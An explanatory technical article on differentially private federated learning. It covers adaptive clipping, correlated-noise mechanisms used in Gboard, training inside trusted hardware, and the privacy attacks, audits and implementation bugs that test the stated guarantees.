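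The drawback is that noise lengthens the updates. After E local steps with learning rate η, the noise in an update has a length of about ηzC√(Ed), where d is the number of parameters. With a million parameters, five steps, η = 0.01 and z = 1, this length is about 22C. The threshold and the noise would then grow at least 22-fold every round. The method can be stable only if ηz√(Ed) stays below 1.

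### DP-LAC: following the loss

*DP-LAC* (Mehmood, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the threshold for fine-tuning language models without measuring update lengths in every round. The first round only chooses a starting value. Each client trains locally, then clips its update to several fractions of its length and adds simulated noise each time. It picks the threshold that gives the loss closest to the loss without clipping or noise, and votes for the nearest of 27 public values between 0.1 and 80. The server adds noise to the vote counts and chooses the value with the highest noisy count. Each client casts only one vote, so this step uses as much of the privacy budget as one training round.

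From then on, the server measures the model's loss on public validation data. If the loss falls, the server multiplies C by the ratio of the new loss to the old one. For example, a fall from 0.60 to 0.54 reduces C from 8 to 7.2. This adjustment leaks no further private information, because the loss depends only on the protected model and public data.

The rule never raises C, so fluctuations in the loss lower C. If the loss alternated between 0.55 and 0.50, C would fall to 15% of its starting value after 20 drops in the loss.

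The main tests fine-tuned a language model with about a billion parameters, using LoRA and 1,000 simulated clients. The accuracies at ε = 4 were:

| Task | DP-LAC | Best earlier method | Quantile clipping | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 78.1% | 68.8% | 55.3% | 92.3% |
| QNLI (question answering) | 62.5% | 61.3% | 53.5% | 83.2% |
| MNLI (inference) | 46.3% | 43.2% | 35.2% | 76.6% |

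In this comparison, the earlier methods trained with ε/3 to account for the privacy budget used in tuning their settings, while DP-LAC trained with the full ε. Mehmood and colleagues report an average relative gain of 6.6% over the best earlier method across all their experiments, which is about 4 percentage points.

DP-LAC also did better when every method had the full budget, default settings and a starting threshold of 8. On SST-2 at ε = 4, it reached 84.4%, against 63.9% for a fixed threshold and 62.1% for quantile clipping. But Andrew and colleagues advise starting low, so starting at 8 may have put their method, quantile clipping, at a disadvantage.

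The noisy vote lowers accuracy by about nine points on both SST-2 and QNLI. With a starting threshold tuned without privacy, DP-LAC would have reached 86.8% on SST-2 and 71.5% on QNLI. The method also used each task's own validation set as public data, which a real operator may not have. A variant that instead uses a third of the privacy budget to measure clients' losses reached 73.7% on SST-2.

### PAC-DP: a threshold for each budget

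*PAC-DP* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lets clients choose different values of ε for protecting their records. Each client adds its own noise, so one with a small ε needs a high noise multiplier and benefits from a lower threshold C. Before training, the server simulates many combinations of ε and C on public or synthetic data, finds the most accurate C for each ε, and fits a curve through the results. Each client then reads its threshold off the curve. All clients keep their thresholds constant for the first 60% of the rounds and then lower them gradually to about a tenth of their initial values.

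The threshold depends only on the client's ε and the round number, so it reveals nothing about the client's records, provided the simulation data are public.

On MNIST at ε = 0.1, Zhou and colleagues report 94.3% accuracy, compared with 49.7% for quantile clipping and 30.5% for NbAFL. Accuracy was 74.4% on heart disease data from four hospitals at the same ε, and 44.2% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1.

The stated privacy budgets may be too low. The accounting treats each round as one noised gradient, but clients train for five local epochs per round. If they add noise at every step, each record contributes to five noised gradients per round, which lowers the effective noise multiplier by a factor of √5 and more than doubles a small ε.

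The fitted curves also need care. For MNIST, the curve is

C = −5.52ε² + 12.07ε + 1.40.

The threshold given by the MNIST formula rises to about 8 at ε = 1.1, then falls, and turns negative above ε ≈ 2.3. The theory in the same paper implies that the best threshold never falls as ε grows, so the formula is unusable outside the range of the simulations. At ε = 1, the MNIST formula gives C = 7.9, while the CIFAR-10 curve gives 2.4. Public data that differ from the clients' data could therefore suggest a poor threshold.

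### The privacy cost of tuning

Trial runs on private data add to the privacy loss of the final model, and even the chosen setting can reveal information about the data. In *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, Papernot and Steinke (2021) trained a simple classifier on 40 points and found that adding eight outliers changed the best value of its one setting. Someone who knew the other data could tell from the chosen value whether the outliers were present. Tuning without privacy and then training privately with the chosen value therefore provides no overall privacy guarantee.

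If each trial is private, the operator can combine the privacy losses of all the trials. With Gaussian noise, each of 25 full training runs needs five times the noise multiplier of a single run to stay within the same total privacy budget.

Publishing only the best model does not necessarily reduce the privacy loss. Suppose each run satisfies ε-differential privacy, and a poor result is e^ε times as likely without a particular client as with it. The best of m runs is poor only if all m are poor, and that is e^(mε) times as likely without the client. A poor final result would be strong evidence that the client was absent.

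Papernot and Steinke avoid this by drawing the number of runs at random and keeping it secret. A poor final result then probably means there were few runs, so it reveals much less about the client. If each run has privacy loss ε and δ = 0, the total loss is at most 3ε when the number of runs follows a geometric distribution and 2ε when it follows a logarithmic one, regardless of the expected number of runs. Under both distributions, the most likely number of runs is one, so the search may end before finding a good setting. A Poisson distribution makes the number more predictable, and it gave the best accuracy for the same privacy budget when they tuned a learning rate on MNIST.

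Tuning on public data uses none of the privacy budget. Andrew and colleagues recommend turning on median clipping and searching for good learning rates on this data, with about 100 clients per round and z = 0.01. The operator then raises z until accuracy starts to drop. For the final run on private data, the operator multiplies z and the number of clients by the same factor, chosen to meet the privacy target. In their Stack Overflow tasks, Andrew and colleagues scaled up from 100 clients at z = 0.01 to 13,958 clients at z ≈ 1.4. If the public data match the private data poorly, the final model is less accurate, but its privacy guarantee still holds.

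## How do deployed systems reduce the noise they need?

The ε of 4.6 for DP-FedAvg depends on choosing participants at random, which a server can't do when phones connect on their own schedules. Google's keyboard, Gboard, instead reduces the noise it needs by correlating noise between rounds, so that later noise cancels part of the earlier noise, and by letting each phone take part only occasionally. In 2026, Google also moved the training from phones to protected server hardware, which makes it easier to space out each phone's contributions.

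### Why later noise should cancel earlier noise

If the server adds each round's average to the model, the model after T rounds is the starting model plus the sum of T noisy averages. Its accuracy therefore depends on the noise in this sum, which grows with √T if the noise is independent across rounds.

Suppose the server adds noise n₁ in round 1, and in round 2 adds fresh noise n₂ minus half of n₁. The running sum then contains n₂ + n₁/2 instead of n₂ + n₁. But this weakens privacy, because an attacker who sees both rounds can add half of the first result to the second. That cancels n₁ and gives the attacker a second noisy measurement of the round 1 updates, scaled by half and hidden only by n₂. The server has to draw stronger noise to compensate.

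Accepting more error in individual gradients to get less error in their running sums is usually worthwhile. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* compares correlated and independent noise at equal privacy over 40 steps of a simple two-dimensional problem. Correlated noise raised the error in the individual gradients from 1.10 to 1.70 but cut the error in their running sums from 6.02 to 2.34.

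### Factoring the running sum

Let X be the matrix whose row t is the sum of the clipped updates in round t. Let A be the matrix with ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it, so row t of AX is the running sum after t rounds. The server chooses two lower-triangular matrices with A = BC̃. (Most papers write C for the second factor. The tilde distinguishes it from the clipping threshold.) If Z is a matrix of independent Gaussian noise, the server releases

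B(C̃X + Z) = A(X + C̃⁻¹Z).

The privacy guarantee follows from the left side. C̃X is a list of weighted sums of the updates, the noise Z hides them, and multiplying by B is post-processing. In practice, the server follows the right side, adding row t of C̃⁻¹Z to the sum of updates in round t and otherwise training as usual. That row uses only noise from the current and earlier rounds.

With correlated Gaussian noise, as with independent noise, the privacy analysis can ignore how one client's update affects everyone's later updates. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* proves this, but it does not hold for every kind of noise.

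Setting C̃ to the identity matrix gives ordinary independent noise. Setting C̃ = A adds separate noise to each running sum, but an update from round 1 appears in all T sums, which raises the sensitivity to C√T. Both choices leave noise of √T × zC in the last sum, so any improvement requires a factor between them.

### Four rounds worked through

One such factor is the square root of A, which gives A when multiplied by itself. For four rounds, B and C̃ both have the rows (1, 0, 0, 0), (1/2, 1, 0, 0), (3/8, 1/2, 1, 0) and (5/16, 3/8, 1/2, 1).

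Suppose each client takes part only once. A client in round 1 contributes to all four weighted sums, with the weights 1, 1/2, 3/8 and 5/16 from the first column. The sensitivity is therefore

C × √(1 + 1/4 + 9/64 + 25/256) ≈ 1.22C,

and each independent draw needs a standard deviation of 1.22zC. Calling the draws n₁ to n₄, the server adds:

- n₁ in round 1
- n₂ − n₁/2 in round 2
- n₃ − n₂/2 − n₁/8 in round 3
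- n₄ − n₃/2 − n₂/8 − n₁/16 in round 4

These add up to n₄ + n₃/2 + 3n₂/8 + 5n₁/16. The coefficients are the same four numbers, so the noise in the last sum has standard deviation 1.22 × 1.22zC ≈ 1.49zC, compared with 2zC for independent noise.

| Running sum after round | Independent noise (× zC) | Square-root factor (× zC) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.44 |
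| 4 | 2.00 | 1.49 |

The square-root factor makes the first sum noisier than independent noise does, but its advantage grows with the length of the run. After 1,000 rounds, the last sum has noise of about 3.3zC with the square-root factor, compared with 31.6zC with independent noise.

### How often, and how far apart

A client that takes part several times contributes to the weighted sums through several columns of C̃. In the worst case, its updates all point in the same direction and the columns add up. For rounds 1 and 3, the combined weights are (1, 1/2, 3/8 + 1, 5/16 + 1/2), which have length 1.95. The columns for two adjacent rounds overlap more, so their sum is longer and requires more noise.

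| Rounds the client joins | Sensitivity with the square-root factor | Noise in last sum, square-root (× zC) | Noise in last sum, independent (× zC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22C | 1.49 | 2.00 |
| 1 and 4 | 1.76C | 2.15 | 2.83 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.95C | 2.38 | 2.83 |
| 1 and 2 | 2.12C | 2.58 | 2.83 |
| All four | 3.40C | 4.15 | 4.00 |

With correlated noise, the gaps between a client's participations matter as well as their number, which is all that matters with independent noise. If every client joins every round, this form of correlated noise does slightly worse than independent noise.

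A deployed system must therefore limit how many times a device may take part and set a minimum number of rounds between participations. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) uses a result that makes the worst case easy to compute. If the columns of C̃ are shifted copies of one sequence that never increases or goes below zero, the worst case is a device that takes part as early and as often as the limits allow.

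Shortening a run slightly can reduce the maximum number of times a client can participate. With a minimum separation of 999 rounds, a client can participate up to three times in a run of 2,000 rounds, for example in rounds 1, 1,000 and 1,999. If the run stops at round 1,998, the maximum is two.

### From trees to buffers

*Practical and Private (Deep) Learning without Sampling or Shuffling* (2021) introduced DP-FTRL, the first widely used method. FTRL stands for "follow the regularized leader", a way of computing each new model from the sum of all gradients so far. DP-FTRL protects that sum with a binary tree of partial sums. Each leaf holds the sum for one round, each node above the leaves holds the sum for two rounds, each node on the next level holds the sum for four, and so on. Every node gets its own noise.

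To find the running sum after round 3, the server adds the node for rounds 1 and 2 to the leaf for round 3, so the result contains only two draws of noise. With 1,024 rounds, the tree has 11 levels. A client that takes part once appears in 11 nodes, so the sensitivity is √11 × C. No running sum needs more than ten nodes, so the noise is at most √110 zC ≈ 10.5zC, compared with 32zC for independent noise. The square-root factor reduces the noise further.

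Later methods choose C̃ by numerical optimisation, which can require heavy computation. *Banded Square Root Matrix Factorization for Differentially Private Model Training* (2024) proposes avoiding this by cutting the square-root factor to a band, so that non-zero entries remain only on the diagonal and a limited number of positions below it. A client's contributions then never overlap if the rounds it joins are at least one band width apart. In the four-round example, a band of two leaves the weights 1 and 1/2. For a client in rounds 1 and 3, this lowers the sensitivity from 1.95C to 1.58C and the noise in the last sum slightly, from 2.38zC to 2.35zC. For a client that takes part only once, the same cut raises the noise from 1.49zC to 1.66zC.

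In one Gboard comparison, with everything else held fixed, replacing the tree with an optimised banded matrix lowered ρ from 0.52 to 0.24. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, this lowers ε from about 6.7 to 4.4. But the server has to store a number of past noise vectors equal to the band's width, which takes about 10 gigabytes for a model with 6.4 million parameters and a band width of 400. The operator also has to guess the number of rounds and the separation in advance, and the method quickly loses its advantage if devices return sooner than expected.

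Buffered linear Toeplitz matrices, or BLTs, avoid most of these problems. "Toeplitz" means that every column is a shifted copy of the first. The server keeps a few buffers, each as large as the model, that hold fading totals of the noise it has already added. In each round, it:

1. draws fresh noise and subtracts a weighted sum of the buffers from it;
2. adds the result to the sum of updates;
3. multiplies each buffer by its own decay factor and adds the noise it has just used.

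Even one buffer can come close to the square-root factor. With a weight of 1/2 and a decay of 3/4, the first column of C̃ starts 1, 0.5, 0.375, 0.28, compared with 1, 0.5, 0.375, 0.31 for the square-root factor. Gboard uses four buffers, so eight numbers describe the whole matrix. Its published parameters for a separation of 400 rounds give a column that starts 1, 0.500, 0.380, 0.313, which is also close to the square-root factor.

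McMahan and colleagues compared the methods on next-word prediction with Stack Overflow posts, using 2,052 rounds and up to six participations at least 342 rounds apart:

| Method | Accuracy at ε = 2 | Accuracy at ε = 8 | Model-sized vectors in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 22.54% | 24.47% | About 11 |
| Banded matrix | 23.21% | 24.86% | 342 |
| BLT | 23.13% | 24.87% | 3 |

The comparison favours the tree because the tree combines its nodes with an improved method that has no memory-efficient implementation. BLTs designed for a single participation reached only about 22.4% at ε = 2, so the design has to account for devices that participate more than once.

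These methods also help outside federated learning. On CIFAR-10 photographs at ε = 9 and δ = 10⁻⁵, *Back to Square Roots* (2025) reports 44.6% accuracy with independent noise after ten passes over the data, 49.8% with the banded square root, and 61.8% with a version that bands the inverse matrix instead. All three figures include the benefit of random sampling. *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* (Choquette-Choo, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023) derives precise error bounds for linear regression that show when correlation helps.

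### Gboard's models and their budgets

In 2022, Google trained a next-word model for Spanish keyboard users with DP-FTRL and a guarantee of ρ = 0.81. Google Research's *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) describes it as, to Google's knowledge, the first production neural network trained directly on user data and announced with a formal guarantee.

By 2023, more than twenty models had followed. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained small networks of 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters with at least 6,500 phones in each round. Pretraining the models on public web text saved about 1,000 rounds. After a phone took part, a timer kept it from taking part again for two to six days.

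Lengthening the timer made a large difference. The 2022 Spanish model used a 24-hour timer, which kept a phone's participations at least 313 rounds apart. With a six-day timer, the separation rose to 526 rounds and ρ fell from 0.81 to 0.35, although the second run was also slightly shorter. The number of available phones limits the separation. At 6,500 phones per round, about 4.2 million phones could fill 647 rounds before any phone had to participate again. Portuguese in Portugal had only about 830,000 phones, enough for 127 rounds. The actual separation was 54 rounds, and ρ reached 1.86.

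Correlated noise complicates the choice of clipping threshold because the tree requires a fixed threshold C. Xu and colleagues could apply a new quantile estimate only when they restarted the tree, which they did after round 128 and then every 1,024 rounds. A German model trained this way made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds. They therefore used quantile clipping mainly in small trial runs, to find a threshold they could then hold constant.

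In five European markets, the private networks clearly beat the simpler word-count models they replaced. In US English, people picked the private model's suggestions 0.39% less often than those of the existing network, which did not use differential privacy, but the private model's accuracy was 0.11% higher.

Secure aggregation protected the updates for two of the next-word models, but the server still added the noise. Training was notably slower with it.

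By May 2025, Google had replaced all its remaining federated keyboard models with differentially private ones. The table shows the range of published privacy budgets. "Rescoring" models reorder candidate words while someone types.

| Gboard model | Noise | ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish (Spain), next word, 2022 | Tree | 0.81 | 8.5 |
| Portuguese (Portugal), next word, 2023 | Tree | 1.86 | 13.7 |
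| US English, next word, with secure aggregation, 2023 | Tree | 0.25 | 4.5 |
| Spanish (Mexico), rescoring | BLT | 1.39 | 11.6 |
| English, rescoring | BLT | 0.29 | 4.8 |
| Indonesian, rescoring | BLT | 0.099 | 2.7 |
| Portuguese (Brazil), rescoring | BLT | 0.022 | 1.2 |

Google published ε for the rescoring models. The other values follow from the exact Gaussian condition with z = 1/√(2ρ), which applies because the total privacy loss is still normally distributed.

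The best result comes from a large population, the roughly 16.6 million phones in Brazil, where no phone had to take part more than once in 2,000 rounds. In another run there, McMahan and colleagues raised the number of phones per round from 6,500 to 12,000 and increased the noise almost proportionally. Some phones could then take part twice, but ρ still fell from 0.022 to 0.014, which brings ε just below 1.

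The "noise multiplier" in these papers is the standard deviation of the independent draws divided by C, whereas z also divides by the sensitivity of C̃. The English rescoring model has a published multiplier of 7.379, but its ρ of 0.29 means that z is only about 1.3.

All these guarantees cover whole devices under the zero-out rule, and they apply to every intermediate model as well as the final one. They don't include the privacy loss from tuning. They also rely on Google to add the noise correctly, which outsiders could not check.

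### Training in trusted hardware

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a new Gboard training system that addresses this problem. The system uses trusted execution environments (TEEs), protected areas of a processor that hide data in memory even from the machine's operator. A TEE can also prove which software it is running by producing a signed fingerprint of the code. This is called remote attestation. Google's system uses AMD and Intel TEEs.

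Training has two stages. First, the devices upload their data:

1. A phone requests an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in TEEs.
2. The phone checks a public log for the key service's software and for an access policy. The policy contains the complete Python training program and the fingerprints of the software that may run it.
3. The phone encrypts its training data, ties the data to that policy and uploads it.

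Then the server trains the model:

4. The key service gives the decryption keys only to TEEs that match the policy.
5. A main TEE runs the training program and shares the work among other TEEs after checking their software.
6. The program trains with clipping and BLT noise, and only noised models leave the hardware.

The phones now send encrypted training data instead of model updates, and the server computes and clips the updates inside the TEEs. This departs from the original idea of federated learning, in which raw data stays on the device. In 2024, Google proposed a broader definition based on clients' control over their data and the programs that may use it. The mathematics of clipping and noise stays the same, but users now depend on the hardware to keep their uploaded data secret.

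The system also has to prevent an operator from restarting a run to collect several noisy versions of the same round, since averaging them would remove noise. Suppose the program publishes a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. It can resume from the state saved after any round from 200 to 205, but not from an earlier state, because it would then publish round 200 again with new noise. The decryption keys also expire. If they last 30 days and collecting the data takes six, 24 days remain for training.

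### Better spacing and a live test

The old system had to use whichever phones were available. Over 38 days of training a Japanese model, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received one but never finished it. The new system collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days and used all of it. That is enough for 2,738 rounds of 6,500 phones each before any phone's data is reused.

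Having all the data in advance lets the program schedule each phone's participations as far apart as possible and design the BLT for that schedule. For an English model at 5,000 rounds, the two systems compare as follows:

| | Old system | TEE system |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum participations per phone | 8 | 3 |
| Minimum separation in rounds | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier needed for ρ = 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |
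| Sensitivity implied by that multiplier | 6.5C | 3.5C |

At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ρ = 0.232 corresponds to ε ≈ 4.3. The better spacing and the matrix that goes with it account for the entire 46% reduction in the noise needed for the same guarantee.

Daly and colleagues then tested an English model on Gboard users, with 3.5 million devices in each group. The new model had ρ = 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the production model after adjusting for the difference in noise mechanism. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ε fell from about 7.5 to 4.1. If the best possible attacker wrongly flagged 1% of non-participants, they could detect about 5% of participants instead of 12%. Typing speed and the share of words users corrected did not change noticeably. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

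The test shows that Google could strengthen the privacy guarantee without making the keyboard worse, but not how much the keyboard could improve at the old privacy budget. The researchers tried only one configuration per model, so further tuning may help.

### What the hardware does not solve

The largest model trained this way so far has 10 million parameters. Daly and colleagues used as few as 14 machines, and they expect much larger models to need graphics processors inside the TEEs and faster communication between them.

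TEEs are also known to be vulnerable to side-channel attacks, in which an operator infers secrets from indirect signs such as timing or memory access patterns, even though the memory is encrypted. A successful attack could be more serious than in the old system, because the TEEs hold users' training data and not just their updates.

Attestation proves which program ran, but someone still has to check that the program is private. The paper's example program sums users' values without clipping them and adds a random integer between −10 and 10 to each total. It only demonstrates the programming interface, but the hardware would run it just as it would run a properly protected training program.

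The system doesn't yet benefit from random sampling because the selection isn't secret. The operator can't read the uploads but can see which ones the program uses in each round. Daly and colleagues suggest shuffling the data in a way that outsiders can verify, or having the program request more uploads than it needs and secretly use only some of them.

If one of these works, the accounting methods mostly exist already. *Scaling up the Banded Matrix Factorization Mechanism for Differentially Private ML* (2024) found that banded matrices combined with sampling beat every other mechanism it tested. *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling* (2026) analyses sampling that keeps a minimum separation between participations. The best matrix may also change with amplification. In a comparison with 2,048 rounds and eight participations, *Beyond Square Roots* (2026) reports that its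 new factors had the lowest error under strong privacy with random allocation, while an optimised banded matrix remained best without amplification.

### What other systems disclose

Google used the same TEE components for statistics before it used them for training. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model in a TEE extracts structured information from users' data, and a second step releases only noised totals. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) combines TEEs with a new secure aggregation protocol, which could make private statistics less dependent on the hardware.

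Apple has used federated learning for Siri's speech recognition and its QuickType keyboard. In Meta's Papaya system, phones send updates whenever they finish computing them, and a TEE on the server combines them. Daly and colleagues describe both companies' systems but give no ε or ρ for either, so their guarantees can't be compared with Gboard's. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing also use protected server hardware, but they answer individual users' requests. Because the user needs an exact answer, these systems keep the request secret instead of adding noise.

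Xu and colleagues compare their privacy budgets with the US Census Bureau's, which had a ρ above 2.6. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, this corresponds to an ε above 16, higher than for any Gboard model in the table. However, the census had to publish detailed population statistics, while Google releases only a model, so we can't tell from these figures which organisation made the better trade-off.

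## Does the guarantee hold against real attacks and in real code?

Noise often stops published attacks even when ε is too large to give a strong formal guarantee. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is little evidence that noise would stop attacks nobody has tried. The guarantee also applies only to the algorithm as specified, and a program can deviate from that algorithm and still train a good model.

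### Attacks on clipped and noised updates

Clipping alone does not stop gradient inversion. Clipping scales a linear layer's weight and bias gradients by the same factor, so an attacker can still recover a single record by dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient. *CENSOR* (2025) reports that clipping defences often fail against existing attacks in federated learning.

Wei and colleagues tested attacks that read the raw gradients of single examples on the client during training. The best attack succeeded on all the handwritten digits and faces and on 97% of CIFAR-10 photographs. They cite two studies in which noise with variance 0.01 stopped such attacks but reduced accuracy by 10% on faces and 30% on CIFAR-100.

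The formal guarantee at that noise level can still be almost worthless. Suppose a client clips an update with a million parameters to length 1 and adds noise with σ = 0.1 to each coordinate. The noise vector has length about 100, so an attacker trying to match the whole update must recover a signal a hundred times shorter than the noise. But an attacker choosing between two candidate updates is affected only by the noise along the line between them, which has standard deviation 0.1. If the candidates have length 1 and point in opposite directions, they are 2 apart, or 20 standard deviations, so the attacker can almost always tell which one was sent. The corresponding ε is about 284 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

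Attackers don't always need a list of candidates either. Suppose σ is 0.01 and the update is one record's gradient for a linear layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. The noise is still ten times as long as the update, but every row of the true gradient is a multiple of the same input x. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, can use that pattern to recover the direction of x with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. Ordinary gradient matching fails here, so a test that used only that attack would have wrongly suggested that the input was safe.

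In de Carvalho Bertoli's membership inference tests from the genomics red-teaming event, the attacker was a server that could query each client's trained model and colluded with one of the four clients. The clients clipped their gradients and added noise during local training, with record-level privacy budgets of ε = 200 or ε = 10. One attack used only the model's loss on each record. The other fed the loss and the outputs of seven classifiers into an eighth classifier.

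| Members identified with at most 1% false positives | No noise | ε = 200 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-based attack | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Combined attack | 46% | 31% | 0% |

Someone who tried only the loss-based attack would have concluded that ε = 200 was enough. No members were detected at ε = 10, but there were only 13 to find, so the true detection rate could still be as high as about 20%.

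The model at ε = 10 may also have learned little that could leak. In a separate simulation of federated training, accuracy at ε = 10 was between 16% and 47% on a task with four classes, where random guessing gives about 25%. Accuracy was 80–85% at ε = 200 and about 93% without noise.

In *Improving Parameter-Efficient Federated Learning with Differentially Private Refactorization* (2026), three membership attacks on federated fine-tuning reached at most 61% accuracy without noise, compared with 50% for guessing. With noise added at ε = 6 and ε = 3, they did about as well as guessing. Because the unprotected model leaked so little to these attacks, the test can't show much about how well the noise protects against them.

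### Turning an attack into a lower bound on ε

Auditing uses attacks in a more informative way. The auditor plants an artificial record or client, called a canary, and measures how well an attack detects it. Differential privacy limits the true-positive rate for a given false-positive rate, so a measured pair of rates rules out every ε that would not allow it:

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate).

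The same formula holds with the true-negative and false-negative rates. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) replaces each measured rate with the less favourable end of its confidence interval, then takes the larger of the two results. Otherwise, a run that happened to have no false positives would imply that ε is infinite.

In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues audited a published training program that claimed ε = 0.21 on handwritten digits. They trained 100,000 models with one extra, mislabelled image and 100,000 without it, and guessed that the image was present whenever a model's loss on it fell below 2.64. This gave 4,922 true positives and 174 false positives. After allowing for chance, the true-positive rate was at least 4.49% and the false-positive rate at most 0.27%, so ε had to be above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value. They say 1,000 models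 would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

An audit can show that ε is too large but cannot show that it is small, because a low result may also come from a weak attack or too few trials.

### Auditing a federated run while it trains

Nobody can repeat a training run on millions of phones a thousand times, so *CANIFE* (2022) instead freezes the model from time to time and simulates rounds with and without a specially crafted canary client. It then extrapolates from those rounds to the whole run, using accounting that assumes Poisson sampling and independent noise.

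Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues (2023), in *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning*, need neither the simulated rounds nor these assumptions. Their method works like this:

1. The auditor adds canary clients, each with its own random direction in the space of model parameters.
2. Whenever a canary takes part, it uploads a vector of length C in its direction.
3. After training, the auditor computes the cosine of the angle between each canary's direction and the final model.
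4. The auditor compares these cosines with those of random directions that never took part, which are close to normal with mean 0 and variance 1/d for d parameters. The two distributions give an estimate of ε.

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so the canaries barely interfere with each other or with the real updates. For a single noisy sum with a million parameters and z = 4.22, the true ε is 1 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The sum's cosines with unused random directions have a standard deviation of 0.001, and its cosines with the canaries average about 0.00024. One canary is far too few to measure that average, but 1,000 canaries measure it to within about 0.00003. In 50 simulations of this case, the estimated ε averaged 0.99, with a standard deviation of 0.14.

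Andrew and colleagues then trained a next-word model with 4.1 million parameters on Stack Overflow posts from 341,000 users, each of whom took part in one of 2,048 rounds. Adding 1,000 canaries lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. To model an attacker who sees every round, they took each canary's highest cosine similarity with any round's update.

| z | Proved ε | Estimate, attacker sees every round | Estimate, attacker sees only the final model |
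|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clipping only) | None | 45,800 | 4.60 |
| 0.050 | 300 | 382 | 1.97 |
| 0.099 | 100 | 89 | 1.18 |
| 0.232 | 30 | 2.7 | 0.57 |

A canary is much easier to detect with access to the intermediate models. In a single round, it has to stand out from that round's noise and about 167 other updates, but in the final model it has to stand out from the noise and updates of all 2,048 rounds. The final-model figures therefore apply only if nobody outside the training system sees the intermediate models. Sending the current model to phones each round breaks that condition, but training inside protected server hardware could meet it.

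The gap between 2.7 and 30 in the last row has another cause. The proof assumes an attacker who knows which round the target took part in, while this attack has to search every round. At z = 0.232, a canary scores about four standard deviations above chance in its own round. But the highest of 2,048 random values is about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the canary is easy to miss.

These figures are estimates for one strong attack, which is why one of them, 382, can exceed the proved limit of 300. The lower bounds with 95% confidence are much smaller, at 0.41 and 0.31 in the last row. With 1,000 canaries, even perfect detection could show an ε of only 6.24, so this kind of bound cannot confirm large values.

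In a comparison on Fashion-MNIST where the proved upper bound on ε was 34.5, *CANIFE* estimated ε at 0.88 and the one-shot method estimated it at 6.8. A separate attack showed that ε was at least 1.82, so *CANIFE*'s estimate was too low. The one-shot estimate is plausible, but nobody knows the true value.

### How close measured bounds come to the proofs

Newer audits from a single run get closer to the proved ε. Earlier ones turned each canary's score into a yes-or-no guess, which discards information. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead adds up each canary's signal over all training steps and compares the distributions of the totals with and without the canary. The researchers trained an image classifier centrally on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 canaries and a proved ε of 8, and let the attacker see every noised gradient. Their lower bound on ε was 6.7, compared with 4.7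 and 3.3 for two earlier methods. The bound relies on the totals being close to normally distributed, which their tests support. The method also gave tighter results than the one-shot federated method on DP-FTRL's tree-based noise.

An attacker who can plant only ordinary training examples does much worse. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) uses carefully designed examples as canaries, but its lower bounds on ε were close to zero when the guarantee was ε = 1, and they varied widely between runs. In one comparison with a guarantee of ε = 10, the two average lower bounds were 0.72 and 0.98.

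The proven ε is therefore nearly tight for an attacker who sees every step and can choose the canary's gradient, but it looks very pessimistic for weaker attackers. Treating the smaller ε measured with weaker attacks as the real one would be a mistake, because a better attack may close the gap after the model is public.

### Faults that make the noise too small

The claim of ε = 0.21 was false because the code divided each record's gradient by the batch size of 4,096 before clipping it, but scaled the noise as if clipping had come first. This made the noise 4,096 times too small. The measured bound of 2.79 is probably far below the true ε, since the attack used only the finished models.

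The developers fixed the program by increasing the noise. Tramèr and colleagues suggest a simple test for this kind of mistake, which is to check that the length of an averaged gradient never exceeds the batch size times the claimed sensitivity. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) found the same mistake in another published method.

A related bug is averaging the updates first and then clipping the result. One client can then greatly change the average, however many others take part. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) tested this bug in a program with a nominal ε of 1.27 and showed that the true value was above 35. The fix is to clip each contribution before adding them together.

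Federated servers can make a similar mistake with the number of clients. Suppose a server is configured for 1,000 clients and sets the noise on the average to zC/1,000, but only 500 report back and it divides their sum by 500. One client can now move the average by C/500, so the noise multiplier is half the planned value, and a round planned for ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵ has an ε of about 2.2. The server can avoid this by adding noise of zC to the sum before dividing.

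Another easy mistake is to use the variance σ² in place of the standard deviation σ. *SnapAudit* (2025) points out that this bug is harmless for privacy when σ is above 1, because it adds too much noise, but weakens the guarantee when σ is below 1. For noise on a federated average, σ is usually far below 1. One DP-FedAvg configuration uses σ = 0.003, and squaring that would make the noise 333 times too small. A test that draws many samples and measures their standard deviation would catch the bug.

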